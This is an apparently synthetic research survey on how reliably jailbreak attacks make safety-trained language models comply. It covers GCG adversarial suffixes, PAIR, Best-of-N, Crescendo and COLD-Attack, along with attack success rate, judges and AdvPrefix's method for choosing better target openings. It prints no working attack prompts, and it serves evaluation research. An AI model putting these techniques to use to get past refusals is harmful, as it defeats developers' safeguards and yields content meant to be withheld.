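# Controllability of jailbreak attacks on language models

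## How jailbreak attacks work and where chance enters

A jailbreak attack is an input, or a series of inputs, that makes a safety-trained language model answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Security researchers write these attacks to find weaknesses, and other people write them to get content the model withholds. An attack is controllable to the extent that it produces the output its author chose and does so again when someone reruns the attack or the model. Many attacks lack one of these properties. For example, a prompt may work once and then fail nine times in a row, or it may get past the refusal every time but produce a useless answer.

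Repeatability also matters to the companies that build these models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has released a framework for rating how serious a jailbreak is. One of the framework's four factors is how easily other people can find and reproduce the technique, as Kumari reports in *Explained* (2026).

### How a model produces an answer

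A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. A decoding procedure then picks one token and adds it to the sequence, and the model computes again. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, this loop runs until the procedure picks a special end token or the text reaches a maximum length.

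The conversion from scores to probabilities has a setting called temperature. With $z_v$ for the score of token $v$ and $T$ for the temperature, *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) gives the probability of picking $v$ as

$$P_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_{v'} e^{z_{v'}/T}}$$

Suppose only three tokens could open an answer: one that begins a refusal, with score 2; one that begins a compliant answer, with score 1; and a third with score 0. At temperature 1, the compliant opening has a probability of about 24%. At temperature 0.5 it drops to 12%, and at temperature 2 it rises to 31%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the refusal opening approaches 100%. Greedy decoding picks the top-scoring token at every step, so here it always opens with the refusal. Most chatbots instead use some form of sampling, which draws each token at random according to the probabilities.

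The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. A fixed prompt therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible answers, and each run of the model draws one of them. If the answers that meet the attacker's aim have a total probability of 30%, the prompt's success probability per attempt, usually written $p$, is 0.3. A single run cannot reveal $p$ because it yields only a success or a failure.

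Computers draw their random numbers from a generator that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence of draws. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) shows that two copies of GPT-2, a small older model, sample the same text when they have the same prompt, decoding rule and seed. Under greedy decoding, the copies can agree without using any random numbers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, notes that commercial services return varying answers even at temperature 0. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of the chipmaker Qualcomm, asked two Claude models twenty harmless questions ten times each at that setting. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

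Jailbreak research involves two random seeds, which papers do not always distinguish. The sampling seed fixes the random choices made while the target model writes its answer. The attack seed fixes the random choices made earlier, while the attacker searches for a prompt.

### Safety training and refusal

A model trained only on internet text will continue almost any text, including text its developers don't want it to produce. Developers therefore train it further, on examples or feedback that favour refusing harmful requests. Kumari attributes the model's vulnerability to jailbreaks to a conflict between training it to follow instructions and training it to refuse some of them. Attackers look for phrasings that lead the model to follow a harmful instruction instead of refusing it.

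Safety training moves probability from compliant answers to refusals, but not necessarily all of it. The formula above gives every token some positive probability, so the probability of a compliant answer never reaches zero, though many decoding settings cut off the least likely tokens before sampling. How much probability remains depends heavily on wording. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) took 309 harmful requests, generated 25 innocent rewordings of each, and found that rewording alone could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Greedy decoding or a handful of samples would have missed a large portion of these shifts.

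One refusal is weak evidence that a model will refuse next time. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 2, an open model from Meta, each of 50 harmful questions 100 times without a jailbreak. The stricter of the two judging methods they report found at least one harmful answer for half of the questions. This figure should be read with some care because some of the outputs were incoherent or off topic, and Llama 2 dates from 2023. Still, the experiment shows that a jailbreak only has to raise the probability of answers that training has made rare.

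### The main families of attack

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in the systematic review *SoK*, describe a jailbreak as the transformation of a harmful request that the model would refuse into a different prompt. Methods differ in how they find the transformation and how much access to the target model they need. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) distinguishes three levels of access. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. A black-box attacker can only send prompts and read replies. A gray-box attacker also sees some internal signals, such as token probabilities.

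**Gradient search.** The method that opened this line of work is Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG leaves the harmful request as it is and appends an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that often looks like gibberish. The search needs a number to improve, and Zou and colleagues chose the probability that the model begins its answer with a given affirmative phrase:

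$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(\text{chosen opening} \mid \text{request} + \text{suffix})$$

A lower $\mathcal{L}$ means a more probable opening. The attack targets the opening because a question has many acceptable full answers, and a search for one exact answer would ignore the others. The attack also relies on the model continuing to comply once it has started, which does not always happen.

Finding the suffix is hard because tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't adjust them gradually, and there are far too many possible replacements to try each one. GCG uses the model's gradients to estimate how much the loss would change if one token replaced another. At each step, it uses these estimates to list promising swaps for every position in the suffix, computes the true loss for a random subset of them, and keeps the swap with the lowest loss. It then repeats the step from the new suffix. Both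 the starting text and the random subsets affect which suffix the search finds.

In the original experiments, GCG made the open model Vicuna produce 99 of 100 harmful behaviours and output a chosen string exactly in 88 of 100 cases. Computing the gradients requires access to a model's weights, but using the resulting suffix does not. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on several open models at once and then tried them on closed ones, where they succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 2.1% of the time on Claude. Those models are long out of use, but attackers still search for prompts on a surrogate model and use them against another. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists such prompts among the threats to models whose weights are secret.

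**Rewriting by another model.** A second language model takes the place of a human attacker and rewords the request. The target model replies, an evaluator scores the reply, and the second model uses the score to write a better attempt. PAIR repeats these steps in a loop. TAP, a related method, develops several lines of attempts and drops the weak ones. The prompts read as ordinary language, and the attacker doesn't need access to the target model's weights. Since the attacking model also samples its text, two runs from the same request can produce quite different prompts.

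**Random variation.** An attacker can also skip careful prompt design and make many small random edits to a request, sending each version until one succeeds. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) does this without access to the model's weights or token probabilities.

**Multi-turn attacks** begin with harmless questions and move gradually towards the forbidden one. The best-known example is Crescendo, which Microsoft researchers described in 2024. Kumari cites Microsoft's statement that it could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges. Each reply becomes part of the input to the next turn, so one unexpected reply early on can change the course of a rerun of the same conversation.

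Xu and colleagues divide attacks more finely, into seven types, with separate types for fixed templates, human persuasion strategies and tricks such as ciphers. Only six of the 34 methods they compare need full access to the model's weights. The boundaries between access categories are somewhat unclear. Xu and colleagues classify one well-known adaptive attack as black-box with a surrogate model, while *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* calls it gray-box because the attack uses token probabilities.

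### Judges and attack success rate

A judge, which can be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether an answer counts as a successful jailbreak. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define a judge as a function that takes the answer and the original request and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The original request matters because the disguised version may look like a question about something else. Nguyen and colleagues compare three automatic judges: a keyword rule that counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success, a classifier trained on human preferences, and a general language model that follows written scoring instructions.

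Chouldechova and colleagues separate the judge from the true criterion, which they picture as an oracle that always correctly identifies whether an answer is a violation. Researchers care about the oracle's verdict but have only the judge's.

The standard summary of an experiment is the attack success rate (ASR). It usually measures the share of harmful requests on which the attack succeeded, and does not directly measure the share of successful attempts or answers. If researchers allow several attempts per request and count the request as broken when any attempt succeeds, the rate rises with the number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. A prompt that works 1% of the time therefore has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries,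 although its chance on each try is still 1%.

### One attack, from request to verdict

Suppose an open-weight model refuses a question, REQUEST. A researcher wants the model to give a specific, relevant and complete answer, so she decides to search for a suffix.

The attacker first chooses an objective that the search can compute. "A specific and complete answer to REQUEST" is hard to put into a formula, so she uses a stand-in, such as the probability of an affirmative opening. This step involves no randomness, but a suffix can score very well on the stand-in and the model may still refuse a sentence later.

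The search comes next, and it may return a different suffix, or none that works, if the attack seed or initialisation changes. Software details also affect the result. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran GCG against one Llama model in several plausible implementations, which differed in details such as conversation formatting and numerical precision. Among the implementations with a system prompt, the ASR ranged from 71% to 85%. That spread could come entirely from these differences rather than from chance, but a reader who sees only one of the figures cannot tell.

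She then sends REQUEST and the suffix to the model, which samples an answer from its distribution. Beyer and colleagues observe that most robustness research uses greedy decoding at this step, and that a prompt that works that way may not work reliably when the model samples, as deployed chatbots do. Changing the sampling seed can turn a success into a refusal even when the suffix stays the same.

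Finally, the judge reads the answer, and it can be consistently wrong. When Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate the request into languages with little training data, the keyword rule reported success in 96.0% of cases and the model with scoring instructions in 2.7%. Of 50 final answers they reviewed from Vicuna, 31 only translated the request back into English, which contains no refusal but doesn't help the attacker. A judge that samples its verdicts can also give different verdicts on the same answer. Monteuuis and colleagues describe ten answers, seven plainly harmful and three borderline, where the judge calls each borderline answer harmful half the time. The measured ASR can then be anywhere from 70% to 100% for the same ten answers.

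A single ASR combines all four stages, so quite different attacks can have the same ASR. Suppose a judge mislabels 10% of successes and 10% of failures. One attack's search finds a usable prompt for 80% of requests, and each such prompt works on half of its attempts. The true success rate on one attempt is 40%, and by the formula of Chouldechova and colleagues the expected measured rate is $0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.6$, or 42%. A second attack's prompts work every time on 40% of requests and never on the rest, so its expected measured rate is also 42%. If the researcher reruns the prompts that truly succeeded, the second attack succeeds on all of them and the first on about half.

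## What it means to control a jailbreak

Researchers use the word "control" for several properties of a jailbreak. Some control the prompt, for example by making it fluent or giving it a certain tone. Others control the output, so that the model writes a particular kind of answer or even an exact string. Neither kind of control guarantees repeatability, so an attack described as controllable may still fail on a rerun.

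### Control over the prompt

*COLD-Attack* has the word "controllability" in its subtitle, and it mostly means control over the prompt. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2024) started from the problem that a filter that blocks improbable text easily catches GCG's gibberish suffixes. They also wanted to test models against more varied prompts than existing searches produced.

They write the attacker's text as $y$ and give each requirement a function $c_i(y)$, which equals 1 if $y$ meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The task is then to

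$$\text{find } y \text{ such that } c_i(y) = 1 \text{ for all } i = 1, \dots, m$$

A controlled jailbreak must succeed as an attack and read fluently. Further requirements can also fix the text's meaning, its sentiment or its position within a longer prompt. Without the requirement that the attack succeed, this is the ordinary problem of controllable text generation, which already had well-developed methods. Guo and colleagues took one of these methods, COLD, and added that requirement.

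Functions that only return 0 or 1 are hard to search with, since a near miss scores the same as a hopeless attempt. COLD-Attack therefore replaces each one with an energy function, a graded score that falls as the text comes closer to meeting the requirement, and adds the scores together with weights:

$$E(y) = \sum_i \lambda_i E_i(y)$$

The energy for attack success is the loss $\mathcal{L}$ that GCG minimises. The fluency energy is low when a language model assigns high probability to each token given the preceding ones. For paraphrases, a third energy compares the new wording with the original request. The search gradually lowers the total energy by adjusting continuous scores for the tokens instead of swapping the tokens themselves, and it adds random noise to escape poor solutions. It converts the scores into text only at the end.

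A weighted sum does not guarantee that the text meets every requirement, because a good score on one can offset a bad score on another, so Guo and colleagues checked each requirement separately. They used 50 harmful requests and four open models of the time: Vicuna, Guanaco, Mistral and Llama 2.

COLD-Attack's suffixes succeeded on between 66% (Llama 2) and 90% (Mistral) of requests, as judged by GPT-4. GCG did about as well or slightly better on three of the models but much worse on Mistral, at 42%. COLD-Attack's advantage was clearer in fluency. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, averaged 25 to 33 for its prompts and 407 to 5,740 for GCG's.

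In a second experiment, the method reworded the request itself and succeeded on 74% to 90% of requests. When GPT-4 simply paraphrased the same requests, no more than 24% succeeded. Guo and colleagues then steered the rewording towards positive or negative words. Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 58% of the positive versions and 40% of the negative ones, while Mistral gave them to 60% and 90%.

The last experiment comes closer to controlling the output. COLD-Attack wrote a passage bridging the harmful request and an ordinary instruction about the answer's tone, keywords, format or style. On Llama 2, the judge found 80% to 88% of the answers harmful, and 64% to 72% followed the added instruction. Without the bridging passage, 10% to 24% followed it. These figures don't show how many answers met both criteria. For the format instruction, 86% of answers were harmful and 72% were correctly formatted,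 so the share that were both could be from 58% to 72%.

None of these figures measures repeatability. For each request, COLD-Attack produced eight candidates and GPT-4 picked the one with the most harmful answer, so a success means at least one of the eight candidates worked once. This also somewhat favors COLD-Attack in the comparison with GCG, which produced only one candidate.

The formulation also gives $c_1(y)$, the success requirement, a single value for each prompt, but a model that samples its answers may comply on one run and refuse on the next. One could instead set $c_1(y) = 1$ only when the prompt's success probability per attempt exceeds some threshold, such as 90%. Estimating that probability for each candidate prompt during the search would take many more runs of the model.

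### Control over the output

Guo and colleagues contrast their approach with an earlier view of attacks as a way to control what the model writes, which they credit to Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*. Jones and colleagues wanted to find bad behaviour in a model before its release. They searched for a prompt $x$ and an output $o$ together, using a score $\phi(x,o)$ for how well the pair shows the behaviour in question:

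$$\text{maximise } \phi(x,o) \text{ subject to } f(x) = o$$

Here $f(x)$ is the text the model generates under greedy decoding. The score can be loose, for example rewarding any toxic statement about a celebrity or any English continuation of a French prompt. It can also be exact, equal to 1 if $o$ is a specified string and 0 otherwise. Many of these targets are harmless, so output control is broader than jailbreaking. The models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, also had no safety training to overcome.

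A gradient-based search can't use the condition $f(x) = o$ directly, because greedy decoding jumps abruptly from one token to another. Jones and colleagues instead added the log-probability of $o$ given $x$ to the score. If that probability is above one half, greedy decoding must produce $o$, because the probability of the whole string can't exceed that of any single token in it, so every token has more than half of the probability at its step. They found that greedy decoding often produced $o$ even when its probability was much lower. This makes the search easier but the results less repeatable, since such a prompt yields $o$ every time under greedy decoding but only occasionally when the model samples.

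Exact control was difficult even for very short strings. Jones and colleagues collected 992 toxic comments of one to three tokens and ran each search method five times per comment with different attack seeds. Their own method, ARCA, did best, but on three-token comments every method failed more often than it succeeded. Because some of these strings may be impossible to produce with any prompt, they also calculated the success rate over only the strings that at least one run of any method had produced. On GPT-2, ARCA still succeeded in only 58% of runs on these three-token strings, against 29% and 4% for the two older methods.

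Success also depends on the kind of target string. When the targets were the names of the 100 US senators, ARCA succeeded in 72% of runs on GPT-2 and 58% on GPT-J. Names that appear often in the training text are probably easier to elicit than arbitrary comments.

### How strict the target is

Output targets differ greatly in how much they demand of an answer. The table lists four common ones, from the loosest to the strictest.

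| Target | What counts as a success | Usual check |
|---|---|---|
| Any non-refusal | Any answer that doesn't refuse, including nonsense | A list of refusal phrases |
| Any harmful answer | Harmful content, even if vague or incomplete | A classifier or a general language model |
| A complete answer to this request | A relevant, specific answer with nothing important missing | Detailed scoring instructions or an expert reader |
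| An exact string | One particular sequence of tokens | Direct comparison |

An attack's success rate can change a lot between closely related targets. In the COLD-Attack experiments, GCG removed the refusal phrases from Mistral's answers for all 50 requests, but the GPT-4 judge called only 42% of the answers harmful. This is partly because the GCG search stopped as soon as the refusal phrases disappeared, without looking for a better prompt. The judge's standard was also fairly loose, since an answer that promoted harm or gave dangerous instructions could count as harmful even if it left out most of what the attacker wanted.

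For a fixed prompt, narrowing the target cannot raise the probability of success, because every complete harmful answer is a harmful answer, and every harmful answer is a non-refusal. Exact strings don't always fit this nesting, since the chosen string may be harmless, such as a senator's name.

Exact strings are also much more sensitive to sampling. Suppose a prompt gives each token of a 200-token answer a 98% probability, given the tokens before it. Greedy decoding produces that answer every time, but sampling produces it with probability $0.98^{200}$, just under 2%. The prompt may still be very reliable for an attacker who wants complete information in any wording, because most of the other samples could be rewordings of the same content. But an attacker who wants the model to pass a particular command to another program may need the exact text.

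The target a researcher reports can also differ from the one the search optimised for. COLD-Attack, like GCG, optimises only for the opening of an answer. AdvPrefix, covered in the next section, is designed to choose openings that lead to complete answers.

### Definitions from control theory

Control theory is the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system, such as an aircraft or a power grid. Engineers first ask whether any input can produce the result they want, then how to find it. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) applied the first question to language models. They define a set $\mathcal{R}_\theta(x)$ that contains every sentence the model generates from the starting text $x$ with probability at least $\theta$. They call a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, there is some $x$ for which $\mathcal{R}_\theta(x)$ contains that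 sentence with $\theta$ close to 1. A sentence is meaningful if someone could have pieced it together from text on the internet, so gibberish doesn't count.

This standard is extremely hard to meet for long answers because, as Soatto and colleagues point out, the probability of reaching any particular sentence approaches zero as the sentence grows longer. They therefore treat a meaning as a class of equivalent sentences and ask whether a user can reach at least one sentence in the class. By this standard, they conclude that a well-trained chatbot is controllable, and that a skilled adversary could in principle steer it to any meaning.

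The conclusion depends on a postulate by Soatto and colleagues that the model's mapping from input meanings to output meanings is effectively one-to-one, and that a user can invert it with high probability by choosing the prompt well. This comes close to assuming that a suitable prompt exists for every meaning. Safety training is designed to make some meanings hard to reach, so the postulate is least certain for the outputs that a jailbreak targets.

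Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, give a definition that is easier to test. The model receives some fixed text $x_0$, and the user may add up to $k$ tokens of control input in front of it. The reachable set $\mathcal{R}^k_y(x_0)$ contains every output that some such input produces. Given a dataset of fixed texts paired with desired outputs $y$, a model is $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable if

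$$\Pr\left[\,y \notin \mathcal{R}^k_y(x_0)\,\right] \le \epsilon$$

In words, inputs of at most $k$ tokens can reach at least a share $1-\epsilon$ of the desired outputs. Bhargava and colleagues assume greedy decoding rather than sampling, so each output is either reachable or not.

They tested three open models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, on passages from Wikipedia. The desired output was always a single token, and they used GCG to search for inputs of four or more tokens. With at most ten control tokens, they could make the model produce the passage's true next token over 97% of the time. When the target was one of the 75 tokens the model ranked most likely, they succeeded over 85% of the time. When they drew targets evenly from the model's whole ranking, the success rate for Falcon-7b fell to 46%.

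Even so, adding four or fewer control tokens made some of the least likely tokens the most likely. A low initial probability is therefore weak protection against a persistent search. The percentages are also lower bounds, since a failed search doesn't prove that no working input exists.

Bhargava and colleagues prove a limit on what control tokens can do in a single self-attention layer, the part of a model that passes information between tokens. Part of the fixed text's contribution to the layer's output may point away from the desired result. If that part is larger than $k\gamma$, where $\gamma$ depends on the layer's weights and the sizes of its inputs, no choice of $k$ control tokens can cancel it. This threshold grows with $k$, so longer prompts can overcome more. The theorem doesn't establish which answers are out of reach for a full model, which has many such layers with other operations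 between them.

### From one token to a whole answer

Bhargava and colleagues left outputs of several tokens to future work. One reason not to extend the 85% figure to long answers is that there are far more possible long answers than short prompts. Under greedy decoding, each input yields exactly one answer. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are roughly $V^{10}$ inputs of up to ten tokens but $V^{200}$ possible sequences of 200 tokens, so ten control tokens can reach at most a tiny fraction of those sequences. Most of the unreachable sequences are gibberish that no attacker wants, so the argument doesn't rule out any particular useful answer, but it does show that a short prompt can't give exact control over arbitrary long strings.

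A single control input must also steer every step of the answer. The poor results of Jones and colleagues on three-token strings suggest that this quickly becomes hard, although they used older models and shorter prompts. But if any complete answer will do, controlling the first few tokens may be enough, which is the assumption behind GCG's objective. The models in these experiments had no safety training that could make them refuse partway through, so the one-token results can't show how hard it is to control a full answer.

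*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a more recent framework mainly from Apple, deals with longer outputs. It treats a conversation as the system and uses a readout map, which does the same job as a judge, to turn each answer into a value, such as its length or the label "unsafe". A value is reachable from a given starting text if inputs drawn at random from a chosen distribution produce it with probability at least $p$. The $\alpha$-controllable set contains the values that are reachable from at least a share $1-\alpha$ of starting texts.

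This definition has a practical advantage, since a tester can estimate reachability without any knowledge of the model's internals. If a value has a probability of at least $p$, the chance that $m$ independent samples all miss it is at most $(1-p)^m$. With $N$ possible values, the chance of missing any reachable one is at most $N(1-p)^m$. To keep this below $\delta$, the tester needs

$$m \ge \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}$$

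samples, and in any case at least $N$. Suppose the only values are "safe" and "unsafe", with $p = 1\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$. The tester then needs 368 samples. If none of them is unsafe, she can be 95% confident that unsafe answers have a probability below 1%.

That guarantee covers only inputs from the distribution she chose. Random draws would almost never include an adversarial suffix, so 368 safe answers to ordinary inputs are very little evidence that the model would resist an attacker who searches for one. Cheng and colleagues warn that their guarantees do not carry over to a new input distribution, readout map or set of starting texts.

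The experiments used harmless tasks, and control was still unreliable. Three small open models had to write stories at a requested level of formality, from 0 to 1, with corrections over five turns of conversation. Without worked examples in the prompt, none of the models could cover the full range. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B still could not. Results also varied by task. Gemma3-4B was almost perfectly controllable when asked for an odd or even number.

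Covering the range is easier than hitting a requested point in it. A larger Qwen model, with 14 billion parameters and given no worked examples, missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, while random levels would have missed by about 0.33. Safety training is therefore not the only cause of poor control. An attacker may be able to get many kinds of answer out of a model with different prompts and still be unable to choose which kind a given prompt will produce.

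### A working definition

A statement about control needs a chosen set of outputs, a stated source of randomness and the probability of landing in the set. If $S$ is the set, $R$ describes which random choices vary and $Y$ is the resulting output, the controllability of an attack is

$$C(S,R) = \Pr_{R}\left[\,Y \in S\,\right]$$

The set $S$ can be any target in the table above, and the researcher uses the judge to estimate whether an output belongs to it. Everything outside $R$ stays fixed, including the model version, the system prompt and the decoding settings.

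If the prompt is fixed and only the sampling seed varies, $C$ is the success probability per attempt, $p$, for the chosen target. All-of-k success tests this kind of control by requiring all $k$ attempts to succeed. If the researcher instead reruns the search with new attack seeds and uses greedy decoding, $C$ measures how reliably the search finds a working prompt. ARCA's 58% is an average of this second kind of $C$ over strings that some search had already reached.

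Several of the other percentages measure something other than $C$. Bhargava and colleagues' 85% is the share of target tokens for which a search found a working input, and because they use greedy decoding, each of those inputs works every time. COLD-Attack's 66% on Llama 2 is the share of requests for which the best of eight candidates succeeded once. An attack could score high on either measure even if its individual prompts usually fail when the model samples. Soatto and colleagues use a standard closer to what an attacker needs for a dependable answer. They let $S$ contain every sentence with the intended meaning, vary the sampling seed, and require $C$ to be close to 1.

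## What the attack optimises and what the model then says

An attacker who wants a dependable prompt would ideally search for one that brings $C$ close to 1. Most searches instead raise the probability that the answer starts with a chosen opening. That probability can reach almost 100% even if the rest of the answer is empty, a joke or a late refusal.

### The ideal objective

Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, write down the objective an attacker would use if computing it cost nothing. Let $\theta$ be the attack prompt, $x$ the harmful request, and $\mathcal{Y}_x$ the set of all answers that a judge would accept as a success for that request. The ideal search solves

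$$\min_{\theta}\; -\log \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}_x} p(y \mid \theta)$$

The sum is the per-attempt success probability $p$, the probability that a sampled answer is in the set. A loss of 0 means the prompt works every time, and 0.69 means it works half the time. In the notation of the previous section, the objective is $-\log C(S,R)$, where $S$ is $\mathcal{Y}_x$ and only the sampling seed varies.

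It matters that the logarithm is outside the sum, because an attacker needs some acceptable answer to be likely but doesn't need all of them to be. Suppose a request has just two acceptable answers. Prompt A gives the first a probability of 90% and the second a probability of one in a million, while prompt B gives each of them 10%. Prompt A is better, since it works 90% of the time and B only 20%, and the ideal objective gives it the lower loss, 0.11 against 1.61. If the attacker added up the logarithms of the separate probabilities instead, A would have a loss of 13.9 and B a loss of 4.6, so the search would select B.

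Nobody can compute this sum, because even a short request has too many acceptable answers to enumerate, differing in wording, order and detail. The attacker could estimate it by sampling answers and counting successes. But if a prompt works once in a thousand attempts, she needs about a thousand answers to see one success, and the search compares many candidate prompts at every step. Zhu and colleagues also considered predicting the rest of an answer from the model's current internal state. Existing techniques predict only a few tokens ahead, whereas a judge often needs hundreds of tokens to tell whether an answer is useful.

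### What the prefix objective leaves out

GCG and many later attacks therefore use the prefix objective, which is the loss $\mathcal{L}$ from the first section, $-\log p(y_p \mid \theta)$, where $y_p$ is the chosen opening. Computing it takes only one pass through the model per candidate prompt. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) links the objective to an earlier observation about prefilling, in which someone who controls the model writes the first words of its answer and lets it continue. A model that starts with an affirmative opening often goes on to comply, so it seemed reasonable to search for prompts that produce that opening.

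The probability of an opening is the total probability of every answer that begins with it:

$$p(y_p \mid \theta) = \sum_{y_c} p(y_p \oplus y_c \mid \theta)$$

Here $y_c$ is any continuation and $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. The sum includes the answers the attacker wants and many she doesn't. Zhu and colleagues sort the unwanted answers that don't refuse outright into two groups. Incomplete answers stop after the opening or follow it with a disclaimer and a refusal. Unfaithful answers are off topic, vague or unrealistic. In one of their examples, the model treated a verb in the request as if it meant something else and gave gardening advice. In another, it moved the request into the plot of a video game.

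The probability that an answer begins with the chosen opening and succeeds is $p(y_p \mid \theta) \times q$, where $q$ is the share of answers with that opening that succeed. The prefix objective raises the first factor but does not include the second. Suppose 95% of answers begin as intended, but only 10% of those are complete and on topic. The prefix loss is then 0.05, which is almost perfect. The prompt's chance of success is only 9.5%, plus at most 5 percentage points from answers that begin some other way.

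The search can even lower $q$. Since $q$ depends on the prompt, a suffix that makes the request look like a joke may raise the probability of a cheerful opening and lower the probability that anything serious follows. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) report such a case in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*. GCG found a suffix that gave Gemma 1.1, an open model from Google, a probability above 60% of starting with the target opening, but the model then completed the answer harmlessly, in a tone they describe as almost mocking.

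### Evidence that the two objectives come apart

Zhu and colleagues measured how often this happens by running GCG with its usual kind of opening on 50 harmful requests against four open models (Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2). They labelled 800 answers by hand and counted an answer as a success only if it was complete, on topic, detailed and realistic. About 90% of the attacks failed on each model.

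The attacks failed in different ways on different models. Llama 2 mostly refused from the first words. Gemma 2 rarely did so, but produced the target opening and then gave an incomplete or unfaithful answer. Both failures were common on Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. An attacker who looked only at the first line of each answer would think that GCG worked far better on Gemma 2 than on Llama 2, although the true success rates were similar.

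Zhu and colleagues next grouped the attacks by the loss the search reached. If the objective were a good proxy for success, attacks with a lower loss would succeed more often. Direct refusals became rarer as the loss fell, but incomplete and unfaithful answers became more common, and the overall failure rate stayed above 80%.

To test whether GCG was finding strange prompts that happened to spoil the rest of the answer, Zhu and colleagues removed the search and prefilled the opening themselves, which brings the loss to zero by construction. Direct refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher than GCG's. This is probably the clearest of the three results, because it shows that even a perfect search for the usual opening would have gained little on these models.

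Zhu and colleagues suspect that developers trained the newer models to recover after an affirmative opening, perhaps on the same openings that attackers commonly use. They had no access to the training data, so this is a guess, but it fits their later finding that unfamiliar openings worked much better.

In *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem on Vicuna, using a much looser standard of success. They plotted the loss on the target text for many adversarial suffixes and used a keyword rule to mark which ones had jailbroken the model. A high loss usually meant failure. At low losses, successes and failures overlapped too much to be told apart by loss. The result comes from one older model and a crude judge. However, the keyword rule would have counted harmless answers without a refusal phrase as successes, so such answers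 cannot explain the low-loss failures.

One possible reason is that a low loss does not guarantee that the opening appears. Zhu and colleagues mention earlier work in which attacks failed because the first token of the target remained unlikely. Suppose the opening has ten tokens. One prompt gives the first token a probability of 20% and each of the others 99%, with the remaining 80% at the first step going to a refusal. A second prompt gives each of the ten tokens 84%. The total losses are almost equal, at 1.70 and 1.74, and when the model samples, either prompt produces the opening about 18% of the time. Under greedy decoding, however, the second prompt always produces the opening, while the first always produces the refusal.

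### Choosing a better opening

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the usual prefix objective is misspecified, because answers that satisfy it may be useless, and overconstrained, because it requires the same opening from every model, even those that would normally begin differently. Much of the search then goes into forcing an unnatural phrase when another would have served the attacker equally well.

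The second fault was tested on Llama 3 by rerunning GCG with an opening closer to the model's usual responses. The final losses were consistently lower, but the success rates stayed the same or rose slightly, so an easier opening did not solve the problem by itself.

Their remedy keeps the prefix objective but chooses the opening separately for each model and request, using two criteria. The first, which concerns $q$, is that the model should often produce a complete and faithful answer when it continues from the opening. The second is that the opening should be easy to elicit, which they estimate from its probability before the search begins. These criteria often conflict, since a longer opening makes the model more likely to go on to answer but is less likely to appear. Zhu and colleagues therefore combine them in a weighted score. The objective can also accept any of several openings by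 adding their probabilities inside the logarithm, as the ideal objective does with full answers.

The table shows the results when GCG searched for a short suffix using the usual opening and using a single chosen one. An automatic judge sorted the answers in this experiment, and the figures are percentages averaged over four search runs.

| Model | Opening | Success | Refusal | Incomplete | Unfaithful |
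|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Usual | 13.0 | 72.3 | 0.0 | 14.6 |
| Llama 2 | Chosen | 24.0 | 70.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3 | Usual | 12.8 | 45.6 | 22.1 | 19.5 |
| Llama 3 | Chosen | 54.6 | 23.7 | 4.1 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | Usual | 16.8 | 48.3 | 16.8 | 18.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | Chosen | 45.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 | 33.0 |
| Gemma 2 | Usual | 11.2 | 4.0 | 17.0 | 67.8 |
| Gemma 2 | Chosen | 42.0 | 17.0 | 6.0 | 35.0 |

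Success rose on every model, mostly for the reasons Zhu and colleagues predicted, but not uniformly. On Llama 3.1, unfaithful answers became more common, probably because the model now gave poor answers to many requests it had previously refused. Gemma 2 refused more often than before. Allowing several openings raised Llama 3.1's success rate to 60% and changed the other models' rates by about two percentage points or less.

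A longer suffix gives the search more freedom and usually lowers the loss, so lengthening it tests whether the objective limits the attack. With the usual opening, the extra length raised success by less than four points on Llama 3, made no difference on Llama 3.1, and slightly reduced success on Gemma 2. With a single chosen opening, it raised success by 9 to 15 points on these three models. A stronger search helps when a lower loss corresponds to better answers, and otherwise it mostly finds better ways to produce the opening.

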